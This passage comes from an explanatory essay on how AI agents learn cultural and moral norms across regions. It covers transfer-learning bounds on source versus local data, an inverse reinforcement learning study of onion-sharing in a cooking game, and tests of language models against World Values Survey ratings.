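where $n$ is the number of recordings. With 200 recordings, the reward for bargaining is about 264 times $c_p$. The correction grows in proportion to the data while the reward for doing the shopping stays fixed, so a large enough collection of source recordings can outweigh almost any practical reason not to haggle.

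Wu and Lin argue that ethical decisions become clearer as designers collect more human data. This is true within one population, and they restrict their method to universal norms, which do not include bargaining norms. But a robot trained on one region's shops becomes more certain as it gets more data from them, and it cannot detect from that data whether shops in another region follow different norms.

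Adding local recordings to the source ones doesn't help much either, since the formula gives every recording equal weight. If the designer has a million recordings from the source region, the robot will keep bargaining until there are more than a million local ones.

The designer could give the source data less weight. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) analyses the effect by assigning each region a "local vote" on each case, equal to how often the case occurs there multiplied by how lopsided people's verdicts on it are. The combined data favours the verdict of the region with the larger weighted vote. Verdicts in the two shopping regions are equally lopsided, so if shops are equally common in both datasets, the source region's verdict prevails once its data has more than half the total weight. If shops are three times as common in the source data, it prevails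 with more than a quarter. This threshold differs from case to case, so a single weight for the whole source dataset can preserve one local norm and reverse another.

### The error that remains

How much accuracy does an agent lose if it learns the source region's norms perfectly and then works in the target region? An answer counts as accurate here if it matches the verdict of a randomly chosen local person. The best an agent can do is side with the local majority on every case, which still means disagreeing with the minority.

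Suppose that a tenth of cases have reversed verdicts, and that 80% of local people agree with each other on those cases. On them, an agent that follows the local majority matches 80% of verdicts, while one that follows the source majority matches 20%. That 60-point gap on a tenth of all cases lowers overall accuracy by six percentage points. If local agreement on the remaining cases is also 80%, the best possible accuracy is 80%, and the source-trained agent stays at 74%.

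The general formula appears in Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*. Write $\eta_Q(x)$ for the share of people in the target region who approve of case $x$, $f$ for the agent's rule and $f_Q^*$ for the rule of following the local majority. The loss, or excess risk, is

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(f)=2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\,\left|\eta_Q(X)-\tfrac12\right|\;\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq f_Q^*(X)\}\right].$$

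The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the agent contradicts the local majority and zero otherwise. In the example it equals one for a tenth of cases, each with $|\eta_Q-\tfrac12|=0.3$, which gives $2\times0.3\times0.1=0.06$.

More source data can't reduce this loss. An agent might be used in either of two target regions, one that agrees with the source region on every case and one that reverses a tenth of its verdicts. The source data is the same either way, so an agent trained only on that data must behave identically in both regions. It will therefore be wrong about some of the reversed cases in at least one region, however many source examples it was trained on.

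The loss depends as much on how far local people agree as on the number of reversals. If they split 55 to 45 on the reversed cases, the agent loses one point instead of six, and if they split 95 to 5, it loses nine. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reversals should be most common among acts that divide people almost evenly, so a robot waiter may lose little, but a chatbot that answers questions about divorce could lose much more. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, though local people may care far more about some than others.

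### What a million source examples are worth

If there are no reversed verdicts, source data can help, and the question is how much. Cai and Wei answer it for posterior drift with one source region and one target region. They show that the best achievable excess risk behaves like

$$\inf_{\hat f}\,\sup_{(P,Q)}\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{E}_Q(\hat f)\;\asymp\;(N+n_Q)^{-r},$$

where

$$N=n_P^{(2\beta+d)/(2\gamma\beta+d)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r=\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}.$$

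The left-hand side is the expected loss of the best possible learning method, $\hat f$, in the worst pair of regions that meets the assumptions. $P$ stands for the source region and $Q$ for the target region. The sign $\asymp$ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors, which the theorem doesn't supply. The exponent $r$ sets how fast the loss falls as examples accumulate. The symbols that make up $N$ and $r$ are:

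- $n_P$ and $n_Q$, the numbers of source and target examples;
- $d$, the number of features that describe a case, such as how loud an act is and how formal the occasion;
- $\beta$, the smoothness, which is between 0 and 1 here and is higher when approval changes gradually as the features change;
- $\alpha$, the margin, which is higher when fewer cases divide local people almost evenly;
- $\gamma$, the relative signal exponent, which describes how clearly the source region's verdicts point to the target region's.

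The exponent $\gamma$ matters most here. Cai and Wei define it by requiring, for every case,

$$\left|\eta_P(x)-\tfrac12\right|\;\geq\; C_\gamma\left|\eta_Q(x)-\tfrac12\right|^{\gamma},$$

where $\eta_P(x)$ is the share of people in the source region who approve and $C_\gamma$ is a constant. Because shares lie within half a point of one half, a larger $\gamma$ permits a much weaker lean in the source region.

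The source examples enter the loss formula only through $N$, which is added to $n_Q$ as though it were a number of local examples. Cai and Wei therefore call $N$ the effective sample size of the source data. With smoothness 1 and two features, the exponent in $N$ simplifies to $2/(\gamma+1)$. The table shows the resulting $N$ for a million source examples. The last column gives the smallest source majority that the definition allows, with $C_\gamma=1$, for a case on which 80% of people in the target region agree.

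| $\gamma$ | Worth of a million source examples, in target examples | Smallest source majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 59% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 53% |

Source data loses value because small majorities are hard to detect. The number of people a researcher must ask to identify the majority view grows with the inverse square of the majority's margin above 50%. If 60% of local people approve of an act, the researcher needs about a hundred answers to detect the majority. When $\gamma$ is 3, the source majority on the same act may be as small as 50.1%, and detecting it takes roughly a million answers.

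The returns also diminish quickly. At $\gamma=3$, a second million source examples raises the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 1,414, the same benefit as roughly 400 local examples. The exponent can also be below 1, which happens when people in the source region share the target region's verdicts but are more united about them. At $\gamma=0.5$, a million source examples are equivalent to a hundred million local ones under the formula. A designer with a choice of source regions might therefore prefer one where people are more united, provided that their verdicts match the target region's.

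These figures shouldn't be applied directly to language models. The theorem assumes only that verdicts change smoothly with the features, so the data needed grows very quickly as features are added. With smoothness 1 and a margin of zero, halving the loss takes 16 times as much data when there are two features and about four million times as much when there are 20. Delphi predicted most of its annotators' verdicts after about 1,400 examples, so models with a lot of prior training clearly use much more structure than smoothness alone. The theorem is a better guide to how source data loses value than to how many examples a particular model needs.

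### When the majorities disagree

Cai and Wei's result rests on a further assumption, that the majorities in both regions fall on the same side of every case:

$$\left(\eta_P(x)-\tfrac12\right)\left(\eta_Q(x)-\tfrac12\right)\geq 0.$$

They justify it with the example of crowdsourcing. A designer may have many labels from casual online workers and a few from experts. The workers make more mistakes, but it is reasonable to assume that they do better than guessing, and both groups are trying to identify the same true answer. In the moral case, this amounts to treating Americans' judgments about table manners as slightly unreliable reports of Sri Lankan norms, when they are in fact reliable reports of American ones.

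A reversed verdict violates the assumption for every value of $\gamma$. If 95% of people in the source region approve of an act and 10% do in the target region, the product is $0.45\times(-0.4)=-0.18$. The effective sample size then no longer measures how much the source data helps, because the loss levels off at the floor calculated above instead of continuing to shrink.

Chen and Feng study a kind of disagreement that fits the evidence on everyday norms fairly well. In the Global Study, people in different societies raised similar objections to the same acts but seemed to give them different weights. Suppose we plot acts by how vulgar and how inconsiderate they are. In each region, a line separates the acts people find acceptable from those they don't, and the line has a different angle where people care more about vulgarity. Acts that fall between two regions' lines are acceptable in one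 region and unacceptable in the other.

For regions like these, Chen and Feng prove that the loss falls in inverse proportion to

$$n+\frac{s^2}{1/m+\tau^2},$$

again up to constants, where $n$ and $m$ are now the numbers of target and source examples, $s$ is the strength of the part of the source signal that points in the target region's direction, and $\tau$ limits the part that points elsewhere. The second term is the effective sample size, and it has a ceiling of $s^2/\tau^2$. With $s=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, which is a tilt of about six degrees, 100 source examples are worth 50 local ones, 10,000 are worth 99, and no number of them is worth more than 100. Under Cai and Wei's assumptions a very patient designer could get by on source data alone, but even a slight tilt rules that out.

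Something similar is true when the agent predicts a number, such as an average offensiveness rating, rather than a yes or no. In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020) proved lower limits on the error of any method that learns linear models or simple neural networks from source and target data. When the two tasks are very similar, both source and target examples reduce this limit. When the tasks differ at all, even infinitely many source examples leave an error that depends on the number of target examples. When they differ a lot, the limit is inversely proportional to the number of target examples and doesn't depend on the number of source examples.

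An exception would be two regions where people in one approved of exactly what people in the other condemned. A designer who knew this could flip every source label and have excellent training data. Chen and Feng show that reweighting the labels without flipping them can do exponentially worse in such a case. But societies rank everyday acts in much the same order, so real regions are unlikely to be exact opposites, and a designer would first need local data to find out which norms to flip.

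### Comparing rules, and pooling many regions

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure the relation between two regions differently. They compare whole rules instead of individual cases. Given a set of candidate rules, the transfer exponent is the smallest $\rho$ for which every rule $h$ satisfies

$$C_\rho\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)\;\geq\;\mathcal{E}_Q(h)^{\rho},$$

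where $\mathcal{E}_P$ and $\mathcal{E}_Q$ are the rule's excess errors in the source and target regions. Taking the constant as 1, a rule that is one percentage point worse than the best in the source region is at most one point worse in the target region if $\rho=1$, but may be ten points worse if $\rho=2$. When verdicts are about equally noisy in both regions, $n_P$ source examples have an effective sample size of $n_P^{1/\rho}$, so a million are worth a million, 1,000 or 100 as $\rho$ goes from 1 to 2 to 3.

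This exponent also covers covariate shift, and it can differ depending on which region supplies the training data. For example, people in two countries might agree on how large a gift to an official can be before it counts as a bribe, but most gifts in the first country are far from that limit, while many in the second are close to it. An agent trained on the second country's data can learn the limit precisely and work well in both countries. One trained on the first country's data would see few gifts near the limit, so it may misjudge many of those in the second. A single figure for the "cultural distance" between two countries can't capture this difference, because distance is the same in both directions.

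Reversed verdicts usually make the transfer exponent infinite, because the best rule in the source region is no longer a best rule in the target region. The effective sample size is then a million to the power of zero, which is one. Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a version of their result for this situation. It adds a term for the excess error of the source region's best rule, which is the same floor as before and doesn't shrink with more source data.

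*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows that pooling data from dozens of regions can fail to help in a target region, even if every region has the same best rule. In its construction, a few regions supply clear data and many supply noisy data, with only a handful of examples each, and the learner isn't told which are which. By chance, so many of the noisy samples look clean but favor the wrong rule that they outweigh the good ones. No method that works from the pooled data alone can then guarantee much better accuracy than the target region's own examples would allow. If a method also has a ranking of the regions by closeness to the target, it can reach any accuracy the designer wants.

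That result applied only to small samples from each region, so bigger samples might still have solved the problem. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves a similar result for samples of any size, but only with a very large number of regions. At a middling noise level, the proof requires at least $n^n$ regions, where $n$ is the number of examples from each. Ten examples per region would require ten billion regions, while the world has about two hundred countries. Hanneke and Xu leave open whether the problem persists with far fewer regions, so their result is a reason not to trust pooling automatically, but it isn't evidence that pooling fails for countries. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that simple pooling is close to optimal when verdicts are clear enough and the regions share the same best rule.

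Hanneke and Kpotufe note that an approximate ranking of regions by their closeness to the target is enough, since swapping two that are about equally close does little damage. Designers already have some rough guides for this, such as geographical closeness and answers to the World Values Survey. *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model* (2026) provides a method for cases where the relation between features and outcomes varies with a known property of each source. The method provably avoids "negative transfer", in which source data makes the results worse than local data alone. A society's score for individualistic morality might serve as such a property, though nobody seems to have tried it.

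### Norms that move

A region's own data can also become outdated. Cai and Wei give change over time as one of their examples of posterior drift. Everything above then applies, with the past as the source region and the present as the target region. Crying, for instance, has become more acceptable over the past two decades. If the majority view of crying on a bus reversed in some region during that time, recordings from 2003 would be as misleading there as recordings from abroad, and adding more recordings from 2003 would not help.

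Examples can at least be ranked by age, because newer ones are usually more relevant. Suppose the robot keeps only the latest 1,000 recordings for each situation, in line with Wu and Lin's suggestion, and the share of shoppers who bargain drops overnight from 95% to 5%. The robot's reward for bargaining turns into a penalty after a little over 500 new recordings, whereas a robot that kept a million old recordings would need another million. A robot that keeps fewer recordings reacts faster but is more easily misled by a few odd shoppers. For a rare situation, such as a funeral, even 500 new recordings might take years to collect.

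Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, argue that agents must keep learning because social mores keep changing. They say that if norms changed, designers would probably have to collect a new dataset for an ethics-shaping agent and retrain it from scratch. Reinforcement learning programs normally experiment less as they gain experience, so that they settle on a policy. Chaput and colleagues built two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that never settle because their learning rates and level of experimentation stay constant.

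QSOM and a standard algorithm, DDPG, were tested in a simulated neighbourhood where homes, offices and a school share electricity. In one test, the agents earned rewards only for avoiding over-consumption until step 2,000, after which fairness between buildings counted equally. In the simplest version of the neighbourhood, QSOM and DDPG scored almost the same when the reward for avoiding over-consumption stayed fixed (0.88 and 0.87, where 1 is about the best possible). When the reward changed partway through, QSOM scored 0.90 and DDPG 0.79. This is decent evidence that QSOM copes better with change. The results from the more realistic version, with seasonal demand, are harder to interpret because QSOM was already well ahead when the reward stayed fixed.

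However, the researchers changed the reward themselves and the agents received the new one at once, so the experiment measures how well an agent relearns after being told about a new norm. A robot in a real shop would also need to detect that the norm had changed, which requires new verdicts or recordings from the people around it. An agent that never stops experimenting will also keep making small mistakes, which people may tolerate less from a robot waiter than from an electricity meter.

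### Planning without the exponent

A designer about to enter a new region doesn't know $\gamma$ or $\rho$, but some training methods reduce this problem. Cai and Wei describe a classifier that works without knowing $\gamma$. To judge a new case, it looks at the most similar examples from both regions, adds more one at a time, and stops when the evidence for one verdict is strong enough. Its guaranteed accuracy is within a logarithmic factor of the ideal. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure for buying data that spends equal and growing amounts on source and target examples until one of the two is sufficient. Its total cost is close to the lowest possible.

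But both guarantees assume that the best rule is the same in the two regions. In the bargaining example, Cai and Wei's classifier would give the verdict of whichever region supplied more of the similar examples, normally the source region. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure can stop after checking source verdicts against unlabelled local cases, in which case it would not detect that local people disagree.

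Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, argue that assumptions like Cai and Wei's are often untestable, and offer a method that doesn't assume the two regions share the same majority verdicts. The agent follows the local majority where the local data shows a clear one, and uses the source region's verdict where local opinion looks close to even. If "clear" means at least 70% agreement, and the local estimates are accurate, no remaining mistake loses more than 40 points on its case. In the example with a tenth of verdicts reversed and 80% local agreement, the six-point loss would disappear. Chen and Feng's method also relies on local data, using a separate set to check whether the source data helps. In the settings studied, both methods do almost as well as local data alone even if the source data is worthless. A designer who has some local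 data therefore risks little by adding source data, as long as the local data determines when the source data is used.

The theorems can't tell a designer how much data to collect. Between $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=3$, the value of a million source examples falls a thousandfold, and the unknown constants could shift it further. The designer also can't easily measure $\gamma$ in advance, because it depends on which way, and how strongly, each population leans in cases that divide it almost evenly. To be fairly confident that a 51% majority is real, a researcher needs about 10,000 answers on that one case.

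The error floor is much easier to estimate. It depends on how many verdicts are reversed in the target region and how strongly people there agree on those cases. The reversals that reduce accuracy the most are those with strong local agreement, which even a small survey can detect. For a designer who already has plenty of source data, asking some people in the target region about the same cases is probably a better use of money than buying more source data.

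## What happened when agents learned from two cultural groups?

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained agents on the behaviour of real people from different groups, whereas the surveys measured what people approve of and the theorems describe idealised learners. They recorded two groups of Americans playing a cooking game. One group was more generous than the other, and the researchers checked whether agents trained on the recordings differed in the same way.

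The researchers propose that agents should learn values as children do, by watching the people around them, instead of following one universal code. In the University of Washington's announcement of the results, co-author Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist, says that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". Earlier research at the university inspired the work by finding that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children.

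The comparison with children is loose, because children also get explanations and scoldings and can ask why, whereas these agents had only recordings of a video game. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning by observation could pick up racial biases, as children do from watching adults. They suggest filtering both what the agent learns from and what it does, but someone would still have to decide which local values to filter out.

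### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, a method introduced by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 that infers a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. In plain imitation, a program learns what people do in each state but not what they are trying to achieve. A reward function represents that aim, so an agent can use it to plan for situations that never came up in the recordings.

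The method can handle a lot of data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used it to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the method's largest published real-world use.

Oliveira and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. A neural network with arbitrary starting settings gives every state of the game a reward, based on features such as whether there is an onion on the counter.
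2. An agent learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much of that reward as it can.
3. The program compares how often the agent visits each state with how often people did.
4. It adjusts the network to raise the reward for states that people visited more often than the agent, and to lower it for states they visited less often. It then returns to step 2.

In round $n$ of this loop, the correction to the reward for state $s$ is

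$$\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu_n(s)],$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often people visited the state and $\mathbb{E}[\mu_n(s)]$ is how often the current agent is expected to. Suppose people give away 16% of their onions and the agent gives away 5%. The correction for states with a shared onion is positive, so their reward rises. When the agent also gives away 16%, the correction is zero.

This variant, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In its simplest form,

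$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward a person can expect after action $a$. Rawat and Rust show that economists use essentially the same formula to infer preferences from choices.

Maximum entropy learning represents a divided group better than ethics shaping does because its formula is meant to reproduce the proportions in the group's behavior. If one group gives away 10% of its onions and another gives away 20%, ethics shaping would produce a policy that practically never shares for either group, which would erase the difference between them. But maximum entropy learning needs recordings of people doing the agent's own task, a limitation Wu and Lin pointed out.

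However, behaviour doesn't determine the reward function uniquely. In the formula, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their values. A group that gives away 16% of its onions must value sharing about 1.66 less than keeping, but values of 0 for sharing and 1.66 for keeping explain this as well as 5 and 6.66 do. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason.

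Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but some affects how an agent behaves elsewhere. For example, a player may hand over an onion because she wants the other cook to do well, or because she wants them to stop asking. Both motives fit the recordings, but only the first would lead her to share in a kitchen where the other cook struggles in silence. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes the general point that reward functions which explain the same behaviour can produce different behaviour in a new environment.

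### Onions across a bridge

The game was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in neighbouring kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. Each soup takes three onions. The cook on the right has to walk much further to fetch them, but the cook on the left can help by putting an onion on a counter between the kitchens, called the "cooperation bridge". Helping takes time that the left-hand cook could have spent making soup.

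The researchers recruited 300 US residents online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist. Everyone played the left-hand cook in the first round. The other cook was a bot that called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, but participants didn't know it was a bot.

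In that round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (about one for every four soups) and White participants 0.14 (about one for every seven). The difference was statistically significant, but the groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, both larger than the averages. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a gap of 0.40 standard deviations. If both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time. The real distributions can't be bell curves, since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, but the figure gives a fair idea of the overlap. Ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

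Some of the gap may be due to gender. Men shared more than women, an effect the researchers describe as twice the size of the cultural one, and men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino participants were still significantly more helpful after controlling for gender, age and politics. But they describe no such adjustment to the recordings used for training, so the "Latino" agent probably learned to share more partly because it had more men to copy.

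In the second round, participants played the disadvantaged cook, and a random half of them got a bot that shared its onions. Everyone then returned to the left-hand kitchen for a third round. People who had received help now shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer significant, although it may not have vanished. One minute of help from a stranger changed people's behaviour by about as much as the original difference between the groups. The agents learned only from the first round, and their features didn't include whether anyone had helped them before, so they couldn't learn to return a favour. Returning favours is one of the seven behaviours that Curry and colleagues expect people to approve of everywhere.

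The stakes were also low, because participants received a flat two dollars and sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues concede that this may have accentuated the difference between the groups, and that the difference might change if people were paid for each soup.

### What the agents learned

The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of these, 476 (16%) ended on the bridge. The researchers trained one reward function on the Latino participants' traces and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained two more on purely generous and purely selfish behaviour.

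Each reward function took in 18 numbers describing the state of the game, such as the agent's position and whether the other cook had an onion. Both groups' functions gave the highest value, scaled to 1, to onions in the agent's own pot. An onion on the bridge was worth 0.38 in the Latino function and 0.12 in the White one, and an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 and 0.08. A designer can read these numbers to see what the agent values and check whether that changes, which Oliveira and colleagues rightly count as an advantage over a large language model. But we can't conclude from them that Latino participants cared three times as much about the other cook, because other reward functions could explain the same play.

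To compare the agents, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio,

$$SR=\frac{\text{average reward per step on the way to the bridge}}{\text{average reward per step on the way to the pot}},$$

after rescaling the rewards. A higher ratio means that the reward function favours sharing more. The selfish agent scored 0.43, the White-trained agent 0.45, the Latino-trained agent 0.65 and the generous agent 0.78. The order is the one the researchers predicted, and it is reasonable evidence that the method picked up the difference between the groups.

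The ratio is more useful for ranking the agents than for judging how generous each one is, and it doesn't measure how often they share. The White-trained agent scored almost the same as the agent trained on pure selfishness, although White participants did share some onions. Even the generous agent scored below 1, which taken literally would mean that it found cooking more rewarding than sharing. Oliveira and colleagues explain that the scores stay away from the extremes because the two paths have features in common, such as the agent's distance from the onion store.

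Each group also had only one trained reward function, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.65 is due to chance. One check would be to split the White participants at random, train an agent on each half, and compare the two agents. If they differed by 0.1, for example, the gap between the groups would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

### New kitchens and a donation task

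An advantage of learning a reward function is that the agent can use it somewhere new. The researchers tested this in six rearranged kitchens without any further training. The earlier version of the paper gives the sharing ratios:

| Kitchen | Steps needed to share, compared with cooking | White-trained agent | Latino-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fewer | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Fewer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
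| 2 | Fewer | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Fewer | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | More | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | About the same | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 | More | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The Latino-trained agent scored higher in every kitchen, so the learned difference isn't just a memorised route. Its highest score came in kitchen 6, where sharing takes more steps than cooking, though we would expect people to share less when it is more work. This may be partly because the ratio averages the reward over the steps, so a longer walk doesn't necessarily lower it. Participants played only the original kitchen, so there is no human behaviour to compare these scores with.

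The last test, "Keep or Donate", replaced the kitchen with decisions about money. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. At every step each loses 1 unit, or occasionally 2, and the first agent decides whether to donate a unit. Every 6 to 10 steps the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer agent gets 2. On average the first agent earns about 1.25 units per step and loses 1.2, so it has very little to spare. The poorer agent earns about 0.25 and can't stay solvent without help.

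The reward function from the cooking game doesn't include money, so the researchers made the connection by hand. They treated onions as a resource, so "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They then carried over the learned values. Both agents got a reward of 1 for having money themselves. The reward for the other agent having money was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one. Running out of money carried a penalty of 1.

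The Latino-trained agent donated more often, even when the researchers made the episodes longer or changed the expenses. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other had nothing, a sensible behaviour that nobody programmed directly. The ranking is unsurprising, because an agent that gets a larger reward when its neighbour has money is almost bound to give more than an otherwise identical agent. People did the hard part of the task, which was recognising that an onion in one situation is like a coin in another.

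Oliveira and colleagues did not ask the participants themselves to play the donation game, so it is also unclear whether Latino participants would donate more money than White ones. They say that if people's choices did not match the agents', the agents would be culturally misaligned. They cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A group's generosity with onions may also be a poor guide to its generosity with money. This is a problem for any plan to learn a region's norms from one convenient activity.

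### Would either agent have failed with the other group?

Oliveira and colleagues compared each agent with the group that trained it and with the other agents, but they didn't score any agent against the other group's expectations. They did not measure how well the White-trained agent predicted Latino participants' moves, or ask Latino participants to play alongside it and say whether it seemed selfish. The experiment shows that different training groups produce different agents. The claim that an agent would fail when moved from one group to the other is an inference from this difference, not an observed result.

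The inference is weaker here than it would be if the two groups had reached opposite verdicts. The groups differed in how often they shared, but participants in both kept most of their onions. The recordings also don't show what anyone approved of. A White participant who rarely shares may be glad to have a neighbour who does, and people who received help in the second round responded by sharing more. If either agent caused offence, it would more likely be the White-trained one among people used to more help. Comparing the two reward functions can't show this asymmetry.

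The experiment isolates the effect of behaviour quite well. Everyone played in the same kitchen with the same bot, so the agents' differences can't be due to the groups facing different situations. In statistical terms, this is posterior drift without much covariate shift. The researchers also recruited only US residents, to keep other characteristics of society constant, so the results provide no direct evidence about moving an agent between countries. Differences between countries could well be larger. Latinos in the United States are not a sample of Latin America, and online workers from the two groups may be more alike than the groups as a whole.

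Both groups were from one country, so the study also shows that national data can hide a difference between groups. If the researchers had pooled their 300 participants, the average would have been about 0.18 onions per soup, closer to the White average because there were more White participants. An agent trained on the pooled data would presumably have behaved in a way that fell between the two groups and matched neither.

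Splitting the data by ethnicity leaves the same problem within each group, because each agent still learns an average that describes many of the group's members badly. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), an announcement from another co-author's university, stresses that such systems should respond to context and not categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. That is hard to reconcile with an agent whose only information about a person is which group's data to use.

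Newer methods try to learn individual differences directly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward function and describe a person's priorities as a set of weights,

$$R(s,a)=\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a),$$

where $R_i$ measures how well an action serves value $i$ and $w_i$ is how much the person cares about it. Their algorithms learn both parts from examples of choices. A designer could in principle learn the $R_i$ once, from everyone, and use local data only for the weights, an approach that would fit the results of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. So far, though, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested the method only in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

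### Would more data help?

Rajesh Rao, senior author on the cooking study, expects the method to scale as agents get more data, and more varied data, from each culture. He suggests that a company could fine-tune its model on a culture's values before deploying it there. But the paper's main open questions include how much data an agent would need to adapt an existing reward function or learn a new one, and which new features it would need.

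The experiment doesn't test Rao's prediction, though it may be right. The researchers chose the number of participants so that they could detect a difference between the human groups, then trained each agent once on all of its group's traces. They did not compare agents trained on smaller and larger amounts of data. Google Maps shows that inverse reinforcement learning can work on an enormous scale, but phones record people's journeys automatically, and nothing comparable records when people think it right to help a stranger.

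The Latino-trained agent learned from only 110 people who each played for one minute, which is less than two hours of play. That was enough to make it differ from the other agent on a single choice, using 18 inputs that the researchers had selected because they were useful for this game. Oliveira and colleagues note that real decisions about helping are rarely so clear-cut. An agent in a real kitchen would have to learn which details matter, which would probably take far more data. The recordings and code are public, so anyone could retrain the agents on 20, 50 or 100 participants to find out how many are needed for the difference to appear.

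## How well do language models judge by the norms of other societies?

The agents in the cooking study learned about generosity only from two groups of players. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including novels, news and travel advice from much of the world. It may already have learned Sri Lankan table manners, for example, before anyone collects local judgments. If so, a new region would need much less data than the theorems suggest. Researchers usually test this by asking models the questions that survey organisations ask people.

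### Comparing a model with a country

In a typical test, a researcher asks a model to rate something on a survey's scale, such as how justifiable divorce is, and compares its answer with those of a country's respondents. Some researchers ask for the model's own answer, which shows its default. Others tell the model to answer as a person from the country would, or to estimate what share of people there would choose each option. The second approach better measures what the model has learned about the country, but the default also matters because users seldom mention where they live.

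Some studies report, as their main result, the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, but a high correlation can hide serious errors. Suppose people in some country rate divorce at −0.3 on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), casual sex at −0.5 and stealing at −0.9, while a model gives 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3. The correlation is a perfect 1 because each of the model's ratings is 0.6 higher than people's, which leaves the order and the gaps unchanged. Yet the model rates divorce and casual sex as justifiable, and people there reject both.

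Another common tool is the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places countries on two axes according to ten World Values Survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Researchers can place a model on the map by having it answer the same questions, then measure its distance from any country. The map can show a broad lean towards the West, but a model placed close to India could still be wrong about the norms for bargaining in Indian restaurants.

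### English-language models in 2023

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested models trained mostly on English text. They compared the models' ratings with those from the World Values Survey, which covered 19 topics in 55 countries, and from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which covered eight topics in 40 countries. To get a rating from a model, they took a phrase such as "getting a divorce" in a named country and compared how likely the model was to call it "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". They averaged the result over five such pairs of judgments.

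GPT-3, the largest model they tested, matched English speakers' moral ratings well, with a correlation of 0.85. Its best correlation was 0.41 with the World Values Survey ratings and 0.66 with Pew's. The drop is partly because the surveys included divisive topics such as divorce, while the English speakers had rated acts such as killing people, which nearly everyone condemns. Comparing countries within the surveys is fairer, and there the models were more accurate about rich Western countries than about the rest. GPT-3 also portrayed the other countries as more tolerant of wife-beating and political violence than people there reported.

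Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller and weaker model, on the survey answers. For combinations of country and topic that the model had not seen, its correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83, while its correlation with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71. Its correlation with the survey was still 0.76 for countries left out of the training data entirely, but only 0.51 for topics left out entirely.

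This is presumably because countries rank many of the surveyed acts in a similar order. A model that had learned only the world's average opinion of each topic would do well on a new country, but it would have no basis for judging a new topic. Real agents constantly encounter new topics, so the lower figure better indicates how well survey training would work for them.

### Having the information without using it

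A model may give the wrong verdict because it never learned the norm, or because it learned the norm but doesn't apply it. More local data is the obvious remedy if the model never learned the norm, but it may do little if the model already has that information.

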